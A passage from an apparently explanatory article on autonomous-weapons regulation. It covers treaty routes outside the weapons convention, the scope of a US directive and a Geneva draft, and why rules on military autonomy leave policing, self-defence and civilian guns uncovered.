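Countries that want binding rules could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single government has a veto. Governments took a similar route outside the convention to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty, so an agreement reached this way might not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons.

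### Police and civilian guns

None of these rules would govern what a police department may buy or what a gun shop may sell. The directive applies to the American military. A passage in the Geneva draft, still in square brackets, limits the draft to the scope of a convention on weapons of war. The draft's description of an autonomous weapon would also exclude a gun lock, because a person chooses the target and the lock can only block the shot.

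Yet police officers and people defending themselves depend much more than soldiers on the judgements about intent and necessity that are hardest for machines. Constitutional law, criminal law and human rights law still apply to policing and self-defence, but these laws were written for human decision-makers. At Kenwood High School, the rule that an alert should stop once staff cancelled it came from the school district's own procedure.
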